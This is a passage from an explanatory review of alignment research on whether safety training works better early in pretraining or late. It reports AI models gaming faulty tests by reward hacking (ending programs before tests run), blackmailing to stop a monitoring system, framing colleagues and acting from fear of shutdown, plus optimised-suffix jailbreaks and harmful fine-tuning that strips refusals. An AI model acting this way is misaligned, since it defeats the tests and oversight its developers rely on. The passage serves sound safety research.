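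Developers can add the material at any point in pretraining or during midtraining, a shorter stage at or just after the end of pretraining that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. Both stages usually come before the model learns to act as an assistant.

### Three starting points

Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They introduced the same safety measures at the start, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%, and trained only on safe text until then. They also trained a control model on safe text throughout.

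A language model rewrote some harmful training texts to keep the facts but explain the danger. The most harmful texts became conversations in which an assistant declines a request. The researchers also inserted a special marker throughout harmful texts, so that the model being trained learned to expect it near harmful content.

The marker makes safer text generation possible. Ordinary decoding picks each token at random from the ten most probable, favouring the more likely ones. A method called SafeBeam instead develops ten candidate answers in parallel and discards the half in which the marker is most likely to come next. If the marker's probabilities in four candidates were 0.01, 0.02, 0.3 and 0.6, SafeBeam would discard the last two.

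Sam and colleagues then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. They tested each base model, tested it again after training it as an assistant, and once more after harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, which often weakens refusals. They also attacked the models with suffixes, strings of characters that an algorithm adjusts until the model complies. These starting points gave the lowest attack success rates:

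| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After training as an assistant | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After harmless mathematics training | about 20% | 0% |
| Attack with an optimised suffix | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The prediction holds for SafeBeam, except under the suffix attack. With ordinary decoding, a delay usually helped. The control model, which never had the safety measures, was the least safe base model under ordinary decoding, so training on safe text alone evidently doesn't teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

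Earlier starts did change the models' internal states. The earlier the measures began, the more cleanly a probe on the last layer separated safe from harmful text, especially when the measures included the marker. But the models with the cleanest separation were not the safest under ordinary decoding. The experiments on refusal similarly found that a model can represent harm well even though that representation has little effect on whether it refuses.

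An earlier start also meant more safety data. The measures applied to all 600 billion tokens in one model, the last 480 billion in another and the last 240 billion in a third. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that more safety data did not consistently make a model safer, and infer that timing itself matters. That doesn't quite follow, because there could be a best amount of safety data as well as a best time to introduce it. An experiment has to hold the amount fixed to separate the effect of timing from that of amount.

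### The same reflections, early or late

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues came much closer to doing that in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). They chose about a tenth of their pretraining documents, half of this text harmful and half harmless. A language model, guided by a written constitution, wrote a short first-person comment for each document. They inserted the comment partway through the document, after a marker that identified the assistant as the comment's author. If a web page claimed that nobody over 55 can learn new software, the comment might say that age is a poor guide to ability and that applicants like Ruth deserve to be judged on their skills.

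One model with 3 billion parameters trained on these reflections throughout 500 billion tokens of pretraining. Another trained on the same reflections only in the final stage, and a third trained on none. All three then trained as assistants on the same 300,000 conversations.

The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training did not target. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and can either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The early model favoured the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the late one, which did no better than the model without reflections. This result is the best evidence in this field that a correction can come too late.

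The late model, however, resisted jailbreaks as well as the early one or slightly better, and both beat the models without reflections. So the effect of timing depends on what the correction is supposed to change. Refusing a harmful request may need only a narrow response that a model can learn at any stage, while weighing one value against another may draw on more of what the model learned in pretraining.

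In a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens, starting early gave an advantage of only about 4 points on the dilemmas. Minder and colleagues take the larger model's bigger advantage as a sign that the benefit grows with scale. It may, but two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and even the larger model is tiny by commercial standards.

The early and late models differed in more than timing. The early model learned to predict each document and its reflection together, whereas the late model had already learned the documents and trained only on the reflections in the final stage. In a smaller experiment, a model that trained on the reflections but not on the harmful documents around them followed the constitution barely better than an ordinary model. So learning the documents and reflections together may matter, as well as learning them early.

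The early values showed up in the dilemmas only if the assistant conversations used in later training were in the same reflective voice as the comments. When the researchers used the conversations' original answers instead, most of the advantage disappeared. The model had learned a character with good values, but later training still had to connect the assistant to that character, a step Minder and colleagues call "persona binding".

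Finally, Minder and colleagues compared the probabilities the models gave to the two options, because the models often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. Giving the honest option a higher probability is weaker evidence that a model values honesty than acting honestly when doing so has a downside.

### When a late start is nearly as good

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found that timing had a much smaller effect in models with 6.9 billion parameters. They generated documents, including news articles, research papers and film summaries, about AIs that make good choices when the stakes are high. Including these documents throughout pretraining and midtraining reduced the base model's misaligned choices on two-option questions from 45% to 9%.

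In another version, the documents appeared only in the last 1% of the base model's training. After both versions were trained as assistants, the early one chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time and the late one 15.2%. The late version was trained on only about a tenth as many tokens of these documents, so the small gap may have nothing to do with timing.

The disagreement with Minder and colleagues may come from how closely the tests resembled the training. Tice and colleagues generated their documents from the same questions used to measure the 45% and 9% figures, though the documents also helped on a separate set of questions drawn from textbooks. Late training may be enough for situations much like those it covers, while unfamiliar dilemmas require something broader.

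OpenAI's experiment on a model similar to o4-mini, which used the same documents in midtraining, supports this. On the original questions, the model that had read about good AIs still did best after later training in reasoning, followed, as expected, by the one without documents and then the one that had read about bad AIs. The differences were smaller on the textbook questions, and the order did not hold in the more realistic chat and agentic tests described earlier. Documents about good AIs helped more against blackmail, but documents about bad AIs helped more on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may simply have made alignment more prominent to the model.

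OpenAI inserted the documents at only one point in training, so we can't tell whether inserting them earlier would have had a longer-lasting effect. But the experiment does show that training a model before it becomes an assistant can still have only a shallow effect.

### What survives further training

Teaching a model something early might have an advantage that no test given straight after training can detect. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, looked for such an advantage using small models and an ordinary skill, predicting text about music. They divided a fixed amount of music data between pretraining and a later stage devoted to it, so that every model saw all of it once. For example, a model might see 75 million tokens in pretraining and the other 225 million later. They then fine-tuned each model on chemistry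 and measured how much it had forgotten about music.

As more of the music data was moved into pretraining, the model became worse at music just before the chemistry training but better at it afterwards. The researchers conclude that it is best to split the data between the two stages. In a related experiment, they trained every model on music until it stopped improving, regardless of what it had seen before. The models then looked almost identical, and the benefit of early exposure appeared only after the chemistry training.

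Starting early has drawbacks too. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by a team at the company DatologyAI, also found less forgetting with early exposure, but recommends starting later in pretraining when the specialised dataset is small. A small dataset has to be repeated many times to last through pretraining, and the model may memorise it.

These results concern knowledge, and values may behave differently. Minder and colleagues ran a similar test by training their finished models on 60,000 chemistry lessons. All the models got worse on the dilemmas, but those with early exposure kept their lead. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and early exposure made no clear difference. Mixing 3,000 of the earlier safety examples into the chemistry lessons kept the rate at about 2% for every model, so a small amount of well-chosen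 late data prevented a loss that hundreds of billions of tokens of early exposure had not prevented.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, found more benefit for safety. After every hundred words or so of pretraining text, they inserted a verdict on whether the passage was safe. The text ended after an "unsafe" verdict, so the model learned to stop itself. They compared this model with one that learned the habit only during assistant training. The early model recognised 91% of unsafe answers, against 80% for the late one. Both kept the habit through harmless fine-tuning. When fine-tuned on harmful answers, the late model soon lost it, while the early one kept it longer.

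The early model had also seen far more verdicts, so this comparison has the same weakness as Sam and colleagues' comparison. The early model's resistance also depended on two precautions by the company running it, which was assumed to mix about 30 safety examples into any customer's data and to prompt the model for a verdict. A person who downloads a model can leave out both. Without them, the early model's attack success rate rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning.

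The earliest correction is to remove harmful material before a model can learn from it. Li, Tang and colleagues tested this in an invented world of drugs and effects. Their training texts could warn that a drug causes heart failure as a side effect, but they removed every text that started from wanting to cause heart failure and named a drug that would do it. The resulting model learned to refuse direct requests for such drugs, but after harmless fine-tuning it fulfilled 43% of them, because it could reverse the facts it had learned. Removing every mention of a harmful effect prevented nearly all of these harmful answers, but lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%.

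### A belief taught in advance

Developers may also want to protect a model against training that hasn't happened yet. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny tried this with reward hacking. Inoculation prompting can keep models that learn to cheat from becoming misaligned in other ways, but the developer has to supply the prompt's explanation of the cheating during that training. Jose and Stastny wanted the model to have the explanation before the training started.

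They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 generated documents that describe reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and repair weaknesses in their tests. The model adopted this view by every measure of belief they tried. When asked directly, it endorsed the view more than the original model did. It also applied the view to related tasks, held to it in multi-turn debates, and judged its own cheating more favourably.

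They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests that it could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. In the runs they compared, the model had learned to cheat almost every time. They measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from an automated auditor, and the other two were how often the model used blackmail to stop a monitoring system and how often it framed a colleague.

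| Before the reinforcement learning | Number of runs | Misalignment scores |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 5 | 0.25–0.36 |
| Documents approving of reward hacking | 4 | 0.37–0.55 |

Every run with the documents ended up more misaligned than any run without them. Nine runs can be split into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and this split is the most extreme, so the probability of getting it by chance is 1/126, about 0.008. The documents had already made the model somewhat worse on the blackmail test before any reinforcement learning, but the result holds without that test (p = 0.016).

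An instruction with much the same message, placed in the prompt during reinforcement learning, kept misalignment about as low as in models that never learned to cheat. The earlier intervention corrected only the surface, because it changed what the model said about cheating but not how learning to cheat changed the model.

However, the documents were early only relative to reinforcement learning. The model had already been through pretraining and its training as an assistant, so a defender of the lateness argument could reply that the documents came too late to undo what pretraining had taught. Tice and colleagues have some evidence against this reply, because their documents about good AIs did not protect models against emergent misalignment. Those documents didn't discuss reward hacking, though, so nobody has yet tested the reply directly.

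### Adding an association and overriding one

Jose and Stastny offer another explanation. Pretraining has presumably taught the model to associate reward hacking with bad character. The documents had to override that association, which should be harder than adding one where none exists.

They checked this with about 19,000 documents claiming that models that hack rewards tend to be consequentialists, meaning that they judge actions by their results. Without the documents, learning to cheat did not noticeably change how often the model gave consequentialist reasons. When the model was trained on the documents first, learning to cheat made it give such reasons much more often. The documents alone had little effect. So teaching a model a belief can direct what it learns later, at least when nothing counteracts that belief.

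The distinction isn't clean, because the approving documents also added an association, between reward hacking and helpfulness, as Jose and Stastny acknowledge. They suspect that the documents may even have strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment. They tested only one model, adjusted only a small set of added weights, and used about 200 million tokens of documents, while pretraining can involve trillions. More documents, or more specific ones, might succeed.

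If the distinction is right, it is bad news for Ruth, because a model that has read thousands of pages linking age with slowness already has an association to override. A few documents about fair hiring might teach it to speak well of older applicants, and even to defend them in a debate, without much changing what it learns from later hiring data. Asking for its opinion would then be a poor test. It would be better to train it on a narrow hiring task and see how its other judgments change.

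### Principles before examples

*Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li and colleagues, shows how useful an added association can be. They trained two copies of a base model on different model specs, which are documents about the model's intended values. One spec attributed a liking for certain cheeses to their low price, and the other attributed it to a preference for American things. Both copies then learned from identical conversations about cheese, which fitted either explanation. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The earlier documents determined which explanation each copy learned.

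They then applied the method to scenarios like the blackmail test described earlier. The documents explained why fear of being shut down leads to bad judgment, and the later conversations showed the model behaving accordingly in simple chats. These are the average rates of misaligned behaviour:

| Model | No alignment training | Conversations with written reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
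|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to this result. With the documents, the models also needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach the same rate.

With enough conversations, though, the advantage could disappear. Li and colleagues increased the number from 1,250 to 80,000. At the upper end, Qwen3-32B reached a rate near zero without the documents if the conversations included written reasoning. The test was then too easy to reveal any remaining difference. Further training might still have revealed a difference, as it did in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment.

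The content of the documents mattered even when the timing was the same. With a spec that only listed rules, Qwen2.5-32B misread its own rules to justify harmful actions 20% of the time. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the reasons behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

### Sufficient, necessary or helpful

Starting early is not enough to make a correction deep. The values that Minder and colleagues instilled early in training hardly affected how the model handled the dilemmas until later training connected those values to the assistant. The model in the invented world of drugs worked out harmful answers from data that never contained them.

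Moving the correction earlier also does not seem necessary. Minder and colleagues' experiments with small models cannot support their claim that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". Anthropic's training on rewritten advice came after everything else the model had learned, and it cut misbehaviour from 22% to about 1% in situations very unlike the training. Jagadeesh and colleagues also obtained broad improvements from reinforcement learning at the end of training. Minder and colleagues could reply that ordinary pretraining text already contains plenty of honest characters for late training to draw on. That may be true, but then developers would only have to bring out the good values already there, rather than insert them early.

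Starting the correction earlier can help, sometimes a great deal. The case is strongest for value judgments in unfamiliar situations and for lessons that must survive further training, and weakest for refusals, which models learn about as well at the end of training. All the experiments that varied the timing within pretraining used models of at most 7 billion parameters, so the size of the benefit in a commercial model is unknown.
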